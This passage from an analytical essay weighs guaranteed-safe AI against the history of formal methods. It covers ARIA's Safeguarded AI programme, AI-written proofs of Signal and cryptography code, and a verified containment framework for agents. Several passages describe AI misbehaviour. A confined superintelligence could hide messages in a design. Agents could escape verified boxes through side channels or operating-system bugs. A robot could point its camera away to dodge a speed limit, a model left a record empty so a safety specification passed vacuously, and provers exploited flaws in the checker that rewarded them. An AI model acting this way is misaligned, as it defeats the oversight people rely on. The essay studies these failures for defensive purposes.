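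Coverity, the company that grew out of this work, became a commercial success, while Microsoft replaced SLAM's product with a tool that usually doesn't produce proofs. So formal methods had a good alternative for finding bugs. The two weren't completely separate, though, since Engler later worked on KLEE, which depended on a solver.

Model checking is a mixed case. Two groups invented it independently, but both worked in program verification, so this is weak evidence that it would have been invented without that field. Earlier work at IBM's Zurich laboratory matters more. By 1978, engineers there were already using a program to search the states of communication protocols for faults such as deadlocks, and someone would probably have extended this method to chips even without program verification. But the verification researchers added temporal logic, which let engineers state many other properties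 and check them with the same tool.

Separation logic is harder to imagine without the ambition. Suppose `*q`, the value that pointer q points to, is 3, and a program sets `*p` to 5. `*q` is still 3 only if p and q point to different addresses. A proof about ten pointers may need a separate fact for each pair, or 45 in all. Separation logic has a symbol, ∗, that means "and, in a separate part of memory". Under its frame rule, if {P} C {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided C doesn't change any variable that R mentions. So a proof about C only has to cover the memory C uses, and whatever was true of the rest stays true.

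The frame rule lets Infer analyse each procedure separately. Someone who only wanted bug reports would have had little reason to look for such a rule, and Engler's group found bugs without it.

### The verifying compiler

In 2003 Hoare revived the grand ambition in *The Verifying Compiler*, which proposed a compiler that would check a program against its specification before anyone ran it. The article lists this idea among past challenges as "abandoned in 1970s". Hoare wanted researchers to adopt it as a "grand challenge", a common project of perhaps a thousand person-years. According to Woodcock's *Verification Challenges* (2019), the proposal grew out of a British exercise that Hoare chaired, which reduced 109 submissions to seven themes.

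One of Hoare's 17 criteria for a grand challenge was that the work should bring benefits "even if the project as a whole fails". When he applied this criterion to the verifying compiler, however, most of the benefits he listed would require a working compiler. For example, he looked forward to commercial software with an 80 per cent chance of needing no correction in its first ten years.

Later proposals set dates or targets. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) hoped to complete the challenge within 50 years of James King's 1969 thesis on a program verifier, and wrote that only 15 years were left. *Verified software* (Hoare and Misra, 2005) called for a million lines of verified code, and *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) set out a 15-year programme.

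| Proposal | Main target | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare, 2003 | A verifying compiler as a standard tool in a widely used programming toolset | No date | Not met; tools such as Dafny are still for specialists |
| Hoare, 2005 | An automatic verifying compiler | About 2020 | Not met |
| Hoare and Misra, 2005 | A repository of over a million lines of verified code, drawn from hundreds of programs | 2025 | Apparently not met as a single repository |
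| Hoare and colleagues, 2007 | One theory of programming, one set of tools, and verified programs that could replace those in service | 2022 | Third part met in places, such as Amazon's authorization engine and the cryptography in Firefox |

The initiative did leave a conference series, a repository and several pilot projects. In one pilot, several teams used different tools to check an existing hand proof about Mondex, an electronic purse. Researchers also experimented with Tokeneer, a system for controlling access to a secure area, which the NSA had commissioned from the British company Praxis. Jones and Thomas report that the NSA found no faults in Tokeneer and that two interns could extend it. Praxis got no further NSA work from the project, but the NSA let the company publish the whole system with its proofs.

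These results are modest next to CompCert and seL4, which had their own institutions and goals. The researchers on those projects shared Hoare's ambition but probably would have done the work without his initiative. No funder seems to have paid for the initiative as one programme, so we can't tell from its missed targets what a thousand person-years would have achieved.

The 2007 manifesto makes its own version of the precedent argument. Hoare and colleagues wrote that even if the project failed, the incremental improvements alone would "more than justify the cost". That is plausible, since a thousand person-years at an assumed 200,000 dollars each would cost 200 million dollars, which is 1 per cent of the lower estimate of what avoidable software errors cost the United States each year. But people working towards a smaller goal might have made many of the same improvements, so this comparison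 doesn't show that the grand ambition was necessary.

Michael Jackson, a software engineer at the Open University, objected to the goal on grounds similar to De Millo and colleagues' point about informal requirements. He thought any formal description of the world around a program would be imperfect, though verification tools could help with the difficulties.

### What ambition gained and cost

An ambitious goal can keep people working on problems that a modest one would let them avoid. Hoare left pointers out of his 1969 logic because they were too difficult, and a toolmaker seeking quick results could have left them out forever. Hoare and colleagues compared correctness to purity in chemistry, an ideal that scientists pursue beyond what any customer needs. Lean is some evidence that such goals also attract talent, since de Moura began it to verify software.

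Ambitious research also uses money that could be spent elsewhere. Britain's Alvey Programme of 1983–87 spent £350 million at 1982 prices on information technology, including formal methods. Its largest software-engineering project included work on Mural, a theorem-proving assistant. Jones and Thomas mention one licence for Mural, to a nuclear research establishment. They don't say how much of the programme's money went to formal methods, so we can't calculate a return. The programme also trained people who may have done useful work later.

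Overpromising can do lasting harm to a field. MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) devotes a chapter to VIPER, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as formally proved, but the proof connecting its specification to its circuits was incomplete. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to market VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence but went out of business in 1991, before a court could decide what counted as a proof.

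It is hard to tell how much harm such cases did. Praxis found that customers were nervous about formal methods, and Amazon's engineers later avoided the word "verification". But some resistance had other causes. Jones and Thomas describe a meeting at Britain's air traffic control company where someone objected to giving the regulator formal proofs because it might find them so convincing that it would always demand them.

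Hoare was inconsistent about promises. PC Gamer's *Turing Award winner Tony Hoare, computing pioneer who invented the Quicksort algorithm* quotes his 1980 Turing Award lecture, in which he warned people not to believe programmers who promise to repeat a success "only bigger and better next time". In 1996, he wrote that nobody should blame researchers when the predictions that justified their funding fail, as long as the research prepared people for the unexpected. That standard suits researchers better than funders, who need accurate predictions to choose between projects.

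### Estimating the counterfactual share

The ranges below are judgements based on these cases, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. They also count delay, so if people use a byproduct for 40 years and it would have arrived ten years later without formal methods, its counterfactual share is 25 per cent. The values are made up to show how the shares combine.

| Byproduct | Counterfactual share | Main reason | Value, out of 100 |
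|---|---|---|---|
| Type systems in mainstream languages | 10–30% | Algol 60 and other languages had types already, but ML added much | 40 |
| Analysers that find bugs | 15–40% | Coverity and fuzzing were alternatives, but some tools need solvers | 30 |
| Hardware model checking | 30–60% | Protocol engineers were already searching states | 15 |
| Sound static analysers | 50–80% | Few people outside verification wanted to cover every run | 5 |
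| Proof assistants | 50–80% | Mathematicians had a separate route through Automath | 5 |
| Verified kernels and compilers | 80–100% | The proof is the product | 5 |

Multiplying each value by its share gives a total of 22 to 46 units, with a midpoint of 34. The shares are highest for the byproducts that the fewest programmers use directly. After the discounts assumed at the beginning, half for similarity to AI and four fifths for timing and relevance, the midpoint gives a fallback payoff of about 3.4 units, down from 5.

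The total is most sensitive to the type systems row. Someone who thinks language designers would never have reached Rust's ownership rules without research on proofs might put that share at 60 per cent, which would bring the midpoint to 50 units, the same as in the original example.

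## First results of guaranteed-safe AI research, 2024 to 2026

Guaranteed-safe AI research now has about two years of results to compare with those assumed discounts. A major funder of the research has already had to decide what to do when its main goal became unattainable.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million and David Dalrymple as director. Under the plan, an AI system would propose, for example, a schedule for a power grid, along with a proof that the schedule keeps the risk of a blackout below a set limit according to a world model. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof and release the schedule only if the proof held. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls the larger hope that such demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should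 operate only through gatekeepers.

The programme had three tracks: tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning track would have given £18 million to one non-profit organisation to train AI systems that could use the tools. Nine teams in the applications track began work on methods for giving quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

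ARIA dropped the machine-learning track in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to think that he would more likely than not choose no winner, because ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The decision is rare direct evidence about a counterfactual share, because the funder itself judged how much its money would add.

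ARIA next cancelled the second phase of the applications track. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, explains that the goal had been to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than an open chat service. That would reduce risk only if developers kept the most dangerous systems off the open market, an assumption ARIA now considers false. Ammann's thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand attackers.

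| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Guarantees for systems such as energy networks and clinical trials | First-phase projects allowed to finish, second phase replaced by a cybersecurity call |
| Theory | One long document defining languages for world models, specifications and proofs | Promised for September; no sign of publication on ARIA's project list late that month |
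| Proof software | A platform that checks and stores proofs | Kolm, a proof database in early development |
| Deployment | Consensus on gatekeepers | No longer the programme's main aim |

In August, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of which were still active. They cover subjects such as the mathematics of probability and ways of combining small models into large ones. On 24 September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still called the document meant to unite them an "intended output", though the agency may not have updated the page.

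The cybersecurity awards are also late. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, gives 1 July as the first-round deadline and also offers £2–3 million for a red team to attack the results. In mid-November ARIA still promised to name the winners "in the coming months". ARIA has opened a second round for blue teams, with decisions due on 30 November (Innovate UK Business Connect).

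The most concrete result from the physical side comes from a project on medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is still working with companies to build and test something the companies would use.

### "Too late" for the original purpose

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in 2026 and stayed on as an adviser. He explained his change of mind in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. When he outlined the agenda in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, and others told him that was far too optimistic. The theory is on track by that schedule, with useful tools due at the end of 2027. But he says the method would have to be ready now to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence.

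He also thinks the politics have changed. His plan required every group with enough computing power to adopt a safe method, and he no longer believes the leading countries would agree to slow down. He cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese project to end dependence on foreign chip-making equipment. He argues that even if the project fails, China's leaders can reasonably expect it to succeed, so they have less reason to accept a deal.

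Dalrymple still thinks the method could work technically, within limits. A confined superintelligence asked to design a face mask could hide a message in the pattern of the design, or choose a version that serves some purpose of its own. He would therefore add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design can be best, and require a proof that the answer is that design. The system could then only give that answer or refuse. His estimate that such tasks produce 5 to 12 per cent of GDP is a guess, but it implies that even a complete success would leave most uses of AI outside the method.

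His revised plan gives the tools a new purpose. He expects both trustworthy and rogue AI systems to exist, and wants the trustworthy ones to use proofs to show each other that their software does what they claim, so that they can cooperate on defence. His admission that the work is late deserves considerable weight because he designed the programme. His confidence that there will be plenty of trustworthy systems deserves less weight because it rests largely on his own conversations with AI models, and he says he can't transfer that evidence to anyone else.

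The Kolm database is meant for those users. It checks proofs piece by piece while many AI agents work on them at once. Dalrymple expects to import theorems that Lean has already checked, and to let Lean users call Kolm. Importing the theorems would save work but add Lean's checker to Kolm's trusted base.

### What people can prove about neural networks

Most of ARIA's programme leaves the large AI model unverified and checks its outputs. Other researchers try to prove properties of the neural network itself, mainly with methods based on abstract interpretation and solvers.

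A common kind of unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute a = max(0, x) in one unit and b = max(0, −x) in another, and output a + b. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval analysis finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so its bound on the output is 2, which raises a false alarm because the true maximum is 1. If we split the problem at x = 0, one of the two units is always 0 in each half, so the output is at most 1 in both halves and the proof succeeds.

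Each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 20 such units could produce about a million cases. Modern tools reduce this number by bounding each unit with sloping lines instead of a flat range and splitting only the cases that remain unsettled.

The usual theorem shows that no change to one particular picture's pixels, up to some small limit, will change the label that a neural network gives it. It doesn't show that the label was right, and it doesn't cover other pictures. The benchmarks in the field's annual competition have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than a thousand times as many. Stating what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than size, because it is easy to write a formula for "the same label after a small change" but not for "a harmless answer".

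The more useful spin-off may be the neural certificate. For the digital filter described earlier, the shrinking quantity Q proved that the output stayed bounded. Engineers can often find such a quantity by algebra for a simple system, but for a complicated one they can train a small network to act as Q, then use a verifier to prove that its output shrinks everywhere it should. Finding the certificate may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes much less. Ammann's thesis relies on this for systems such as power grids, and ARIA funds at least one project on a version for systems that involve chance.

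This research was well under way before anyone used the term "guaranteed-safe AI", so the new programme can be credited only with extending it.

### Vericoding

In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, among them Tegmark and Dougherty, published a benchmark for what they called vericoding, in which an AI model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. For the function `largest`, for instance, the model would receive the precondition and postcondition and have to write the loop and the claim needed for the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

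| Language | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82 per cent |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 44 per cent |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27 per cent |

One reason for the gap between the languages is that Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an SMT solver, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the steps. The three sets of problems also differ, so the figures don't show that Lean is three times as hard. On the related task of writing proofs for Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

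These were short problems that came with a specification, and the models tested are now old. By 2026 researchers had moved on to code in real use.

### Verified software that people use

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, a paper from August 2026, describes a system called CryptoProver. One of its targets was curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses for cryptography. People supplied contracts stating what each of the library's public functions must do, along with a set of facts to trust. The system then wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours without changing the code that runs, at a recorded cost of $467 for the AI model. The proof covers only the portable version of the library, not the faster versions that use processor instructions for handling several numbers at once.

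Microsoft has also carried out part of its plan for SymCrypt. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) announces the release of verified Rust code, specifications and proofs for two published standards, the hash function SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that a quantum computer should not be able to break.

The largest result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind reported that AI agents had verified core parts of Signal's encryption (Kohli and Chaudhuri 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). Signal protects a conversation by constantly changing its encryption keys. In simplified form, the app computes each message's key from the previous one with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. A thief who steals the fifth key can compute the sixth but not the fourth, so earlier messages stay secret. The two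 phones also keep mixing in new random secrets, after which the thief can't compute later keys unless he still has access to a phone.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes a project in which people and AI models together turned goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then wrote the proofs in Lean. Other agents audited the result and flagged about 1 per cent of it for people to examine. The work took four weeks.

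The proof is about the machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million on proving that the instructions implement it. Kohli and Chaudhuri give a figure of "over three million" in their own summary, perhaps because they count differently.

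The team also tested its specifications by putting two repaired bugs back into a copy of the code. The system proved that both altered versions were insecure. This is a good answer to the worry that a weak specification will accept anything. But because both bugs were already known, the specification writers could have had them in mind.

The proof covers less than some headlines implied. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that it covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof assumes that the low-level cryptography works, and readers have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. Those lines are a tiny fraction of the proof, but descriptions of this kind can contain errors. CompCert's formal description of a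 processor once left out a limit on the size of numbers.

The four-week figure also understates the effort. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal had already verified some of its code, which sped up the work, and that Google hasn't disclosed the cost.

### Faults outside the proofs

AI-written proofs, like human ones, seem to leave faults in the code they don't cover. When kirancodes ran lean-zip on huge numbers of random files, the proofs held, but the tests found a memory error in Lean's unverified runtime system, which every compiled Lean program depends on. They also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which the agents had not verified. Fonseca's audit of verified distributed systems found the same pattern in 2017.

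Translation between languages is another weak point. To prove facts about Rust code in Lean, a tool first has to translate the code into Lean, and a mistake there makes the proof describe a different program. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) cites a critique alleging "structural gaps" in one such tool, Hax. DeepMind avoided this step by working from machine code, but then needed a model of the processor.

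### What came from guaranteed-safe AI

Very little of this software came from research explicitly aimed at guaranteed-safe AI. The clearest contributions are the vericoding benchmark and the work of the Beneficial AI Foundation, Tegmark's organisation, which has been verifying curve25519-dalek in Lean and building tools to coordinate such projects. By May 2026 the foundation had also announced Signal Shot, a project for end-to-end verification of the Signal protocol. Six months later Google DeepMind reported completing a large part of the verification planned for Signal Shot. It is unclear how much the foundation's work contributed to this result, but DeepMind had a strong model and enough reason to do the work without being committed to the guaranteed-safe AI agenda.

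Metz, in *Cyber Defence* (*The New York Times*), links the rush into software verification to AI systems that can now find and exploit bugs very quickly, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups among the companies involved. Clark Barrett of Stanford, a leading developer of SMT solvers, is a founder of one of the start-ups, &Truth. Alcides Fonseca (not the author of the 2017 audit) adds in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's Aristotle has repaired bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results. These efforts are further byproducts of formal methods because they build on Lean and on solvers, though AI does the work.

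ARIA dropped its machine-learning track because companies would do the work anyway, but it then chose cybersecurity, where companies are also doing much of the work. It argued that the need is urgent and that software gives quick feedback. Both are true, but they also give everyone else reason to work on cybersecurity. ARIA may still add something by funding open tools or work to secure software that no company would profit from securing, such as the connections between parts of a water system. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for such connections.

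The theory of world models aims to give power grids, aircraft and drug factories a single mathematical language. No company appears to be working on one, so ARIA should get much of the credit if the theory proves useful. It has no users yet, but two years is far too short to call that a failure, since the byproducts of formal methods mostly took decades to reach industry. However, the precedent argument also depends on the results arriving in time, and the programme's first director has conceded that they will come too late for what he originally wanted.

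ARIA also plans to release its toolkit to AI companies as training material. Dalrymple says both sides would benefit, because better models would make the tools more useful. As with Lean, some people would consider part of this a drawback.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who did the work or paid for it. This is less of a problem for the proofs than it would be for most research, because DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checker. It is more of a problem for claims about cost, human effort and scope, which no checker can confirm. ARIA's red team should provide a more independent test, because it will attack each blue team's software during the work, which runs in eight-week cycles, although ARIA will be paying both sides.

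## How far the record of formal methods applies to AI

The comparison between guaranteed-safe AI and formal methods is strongest for ordinary software and weaker for agents, physical machines and people. Most of the byproducts that spread had a property people could write down, an automatic check that took little effort to run, and somebody willing to pay. Unlike developers of guaranteed-safe AI, Milner and the Cousots never had to worry that their tools might help build the systems they were meant to control.

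### What people can write down

Memory safety means the same thing in every program, so language designers need to define it only once. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on eight levels, from 0 to 7. Most of the successful byproducts would sit around level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state. Level 7 would cover everything people might want in every context. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because those properties usually have no formula.

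A rough specification is also riskier when an AI system is optimising against it. Suppose a rule limits a warehouse robot's speed whenever its camera detects a person. A system optimising strongly for fast deliveries might point the camera at the floor to avoid the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm can work well in normal conditions and fail once a system optimises for it. This was rarely a problem for type systems, because few programmers tried to defeat them.

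Some physical systems allow a weaker check that a machine can run. Ammann describes a design with two controllers. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while a simple, verified controller stands by, able to land it safely from anywhere in a certain region. Before each step, a checker predicts whether the drone would leave that region within two more steps, and if so the simple controller takes over. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI system's long-term plans. But the engineers need a good model of how the drone flies, and the design doesn't carry over to harmful conversations, which have no equivalent of a safe landing.

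### Constraining the AI system

A proof about Signal's encryption constrains the software, whoever wrote it. It doesn't limit what an AI system may do elsewhere.

Proofs about the AI model itself are much harder. Dougherty calls them a "nonstarter". He points to a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues to prove facts about tiny versions of the networks behind language models. The computation needed for checking grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much. Singh and Chawla, however, think formal methods can prove that trained models have desired safety properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, but lists AI-written code and the software that contains AI systems as targets for proof.

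In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied formal verification to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The framework is ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. Their policy lets an agent read files only inside a set folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. They represented the AI model in Dafny as a procedure that may return any request, and proved that the framework obeys the policy in every case. If the folder is `/work` and the model requests `/home/keys`, the framework refuses. The result doesn't depend on the model's training, goals or intelligence.

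Moon and Varshney's verified agent framework is probably the closest AI counterpart to a type system. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path in under three seconds. But the theorem holds only if everything the agent does passes through the framework, so a bug in the operating system could let the agent bypass it. An approved tool that runs arbitrary commands would make the guarantee almost worthless. The verified framework is also minimal, and a policy about files and tools can't stop an agent from lying.

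A familiar problem with specifications also appeared in one experiment. A model that could see the code left empty a record that the safety rule referred to. The rule "every file on the list is in `/work`" is always true if nothing ever goes on the list. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks.

### Partial protection and capable attackers

Android became safer even though most of its old code stayed in C++. Partial coverage may help less against a very capable AI system. Suppose a program has ten faults, any one of which is enough for a break-in, and verification removes nine. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each fault, the chance of a break-in falls from 65 to 10 per cent. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each fault, the chance of a break-in falls only from nearly 100 to 90 per cent.

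Verification is more useful against a strong attacker when it covers a point that every attack must pass through, which is the aim of containment. But Dougherty expects a superintelligent system to escape even a verified box through side channels, physical effects such as timing that the proof leaves out. He treats proofs as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and argues that secure infrastructure would at least slow an AI system trying to take over. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly claims only that verification can secure substantial portions of vulnerable components.

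Attackers can also target the checker. GasStationManager (2025) points out in the Lean forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* that enough exploration will find any flaw in the checker that rewards AI provers during training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already found one exploit. A better checker also speeds up AI capability through these rewards.

Companies will pay for at least some of this work, since they already buy security and those that deploy agents have reason to want limits on them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a developer must repeat expensive safety tests for every new AI system but could reuse a specification and a verifier at much lower cost. Type systems have similar economics. Protection against an AI takeover is a public good, though, so the owner of a power grid has little reason to pay for all the security that would be worthwhile to everyone else.

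### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is mainly about the physical world. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the sciences most relevant to AI safety have no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. He cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect proofs about the code would leave about four fifths of the risk. In biology, he notes, one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Accurate predictions would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

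Ammann replies that Dickson demands more precision than a safety guarantee needs. A model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. A monitor can also compare the model with reality while the system runs and switch to a cautious backup if they diverge. This is a good answer for machines that engineers understand well, but it is less persuasive when the model must include people, because a model loose enough to cover everything a person might do could rule out almost every useful action.

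Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. That suggests such a model could exist, but people might not be able to read it or have it in time.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, which may have a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which moves much of the problem into the hardware.

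Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool that he estimates a million developers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even small language models are far too large to reason about, and that treating their rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. He thinks a proof that a DNA sequence is safe would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He argues that such software won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and that anyone can turn a tool that gives advice into an agent by running it in a loop.

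Ammann largely agrees about the models, but says guaranteed-safe AI checks their outputs instead. Omohundro, commenting on her post, says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and the machine would refuse anything else. This replaces a property nobody can write down with a simple one, and leaves the board to judge which DNA is safe.

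Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots. She thinks it suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objected in a comment that advocates discuss easy domains to show the approach is feasible and advanced AI to show it is important. This seems right, and it applies to the precedent argument too, because the byproducts that are easiest to build may have the least to do with AI risk. He also called the programme "vaporware", which another commenter thought unfair less than a year after the framework paper. By 2026 the label was plainly wrong for verified software, though much less so for physical systems.

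### Which objections affect the fallback payoff

| Objection | Effect on the full goal | Effect on the fallback payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can model bodies or people well enough | Severe | Reduces the value of world-model tools only |
| Large models are too big to verify | Small, because a gatekeeper checks their outputs | Rules out proofs about the models |
| AI will help with modelling too late | Severe | Small for software, larger for physical systems |
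| A proof can't identify the machine in front of us | Serious | Serious for chips and sensors, smaller for open-source software |
| Verified tools can't replace general AI | Severe | Small, since general AI systems can use verified software |
| Better software security is not AI safety | None | Serious, because it questions the payoff's relevance |
| Better provers speed up AI capability | Serious | Serious |

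The objection about software security came up in the discussion under Ammann's post. One reply was that AI companies are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so even a well-behaved AI system could end up in hostile hands. Ammann adds that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, while verified software favours the defender. These are good reasons to count better security as some contribution to AI safety, but most of its benefits would be worth having without AI.

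### An illustrative estimate

For each byproduct, we can multiply the chance that the programme builds it, the counterfactual share, the chance that it arrives in time, the share of its value that bears on AI risk, and its value. Because timing has its own column, the counterfactual share here means the chance that nobody else would deliver the byproduct by the deadline. **Every input below is an assumption.** The five byproducts are together worth 100 units if all are widely used.

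For timing, assume that people need the byproducts in 10 years and that the lag from research to use follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. If m is the median lag and the spread is 0.5, the chance of arriving in time is

Φ(ln(10/m) / 0.5),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For a median of 25 years, close to the 26 in the histories of formal methods, the expression in brackets is −1.83 and the chance is about 3 per cent. For a median of 8 years, close to the delays measured from a later start, it is 0.45 and the chance is about 67 per cent.

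| Byproduct | Chance built | Counterfactual share | Median lag | Chance in time | Bearing on AI risk | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified infrastructure software | 90% | 10% | 8 years | 67% | 30% | 40 | 0.7 |
| Verified limits on agents | 70% | 30% | 8 years | 67% | 80% | 20 | 2.3 |
| Proof and specification tools | 90% | 20% | 8 years | 67% | 30% | 15 | 0.5 |
| Verified chips and sensors | 50% | 50% | 15 years | 21% | 80% | 10 | 0.4 |
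| World models of physical systems | 30% | 80% | 25 years | 3% | 50% | 15 | 0.1 |

The total is 4.0 units. It is close to the 3.4 units calculated earlier from the history of formal methods, but this is a coincidence, since the units measure different things. To find out which input matters most, we can set one column at a time to the same low or high value in every row and leave the others unchanged.

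| Input | Low and high assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance built | 50% and 100% | 2.8 to 5.7 |
| Counterfactual share | 10% and 50% | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| Median lag | 25 years and 8 years | 0.3 to 6.1 |
| Bearing on AI risk | 20% and 80% | 1.5 to 6.2 |

Timing affects the total most, with a 20-fold difference between the low and high totals, compared with fivefold for the counterfactual share. If people need the byproducts in 5 years instead of 10, the original total drops from 4.0 to 0.9.

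In the formula, only the ratio of the deadline to the median lag matters, so if faster AI progress cut both in half, the chance of arriving in time would stay the same. Ammann and Dickson can therefore agree that AI will speed up verification. They disagree about whether it will speed up verification more than it brings forward the danger.

### Raising the payoff now

The easiest way to shorten the lag is probably to find users early. Astrée's designers worked on real avionics code from the start, whereas PSOS had a design but no users. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now divides the work between long-term research on tools and teams that apply current methods to consequential problems, a sensible response to its change of course. Those teams should also influence which tools the researchers build. If early users cut the median lag for world models from 25 years to 8, the result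 in the world models row would rise from 0.1 to 1.2 units.

A programme should also choose narrow properties that outsiders can check, such as a list of approved DNA sequences or a folder that an agent can't leave. For agents, this means persuading framework designers to offer a small set of specific actions instead of a general command line, which is much easier before businesses depend on the command line.

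Reusable tools can keep the work useful if the programme ends. The KSOS code proofs stalled partly because SRI's tools weren't ready. A new project could build on a checker that other people already maintain and publish its specifications and test cases so that another team can continue the work.

Work that companies are already doing has a low counterfactual share, which is a reason to avoid it. Under the assumptions above, even doubling the value of verified infrastructure software would add only 0.7 units. Doubling the counterfactual share of verified limits on agents, perhaps by choosing open-source frameworks that no company plans to verify, would add 2.3 units.

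Open release helped Everest's cryptography spread, but it also gives training material to anyone building more capable AI. A programme could release verified components and specifications freely but be more careful with large collections of proofs. If the proof and specification tools did as much harm as the good the table assumes, the total would fall from 4.0 to 2.9 units.
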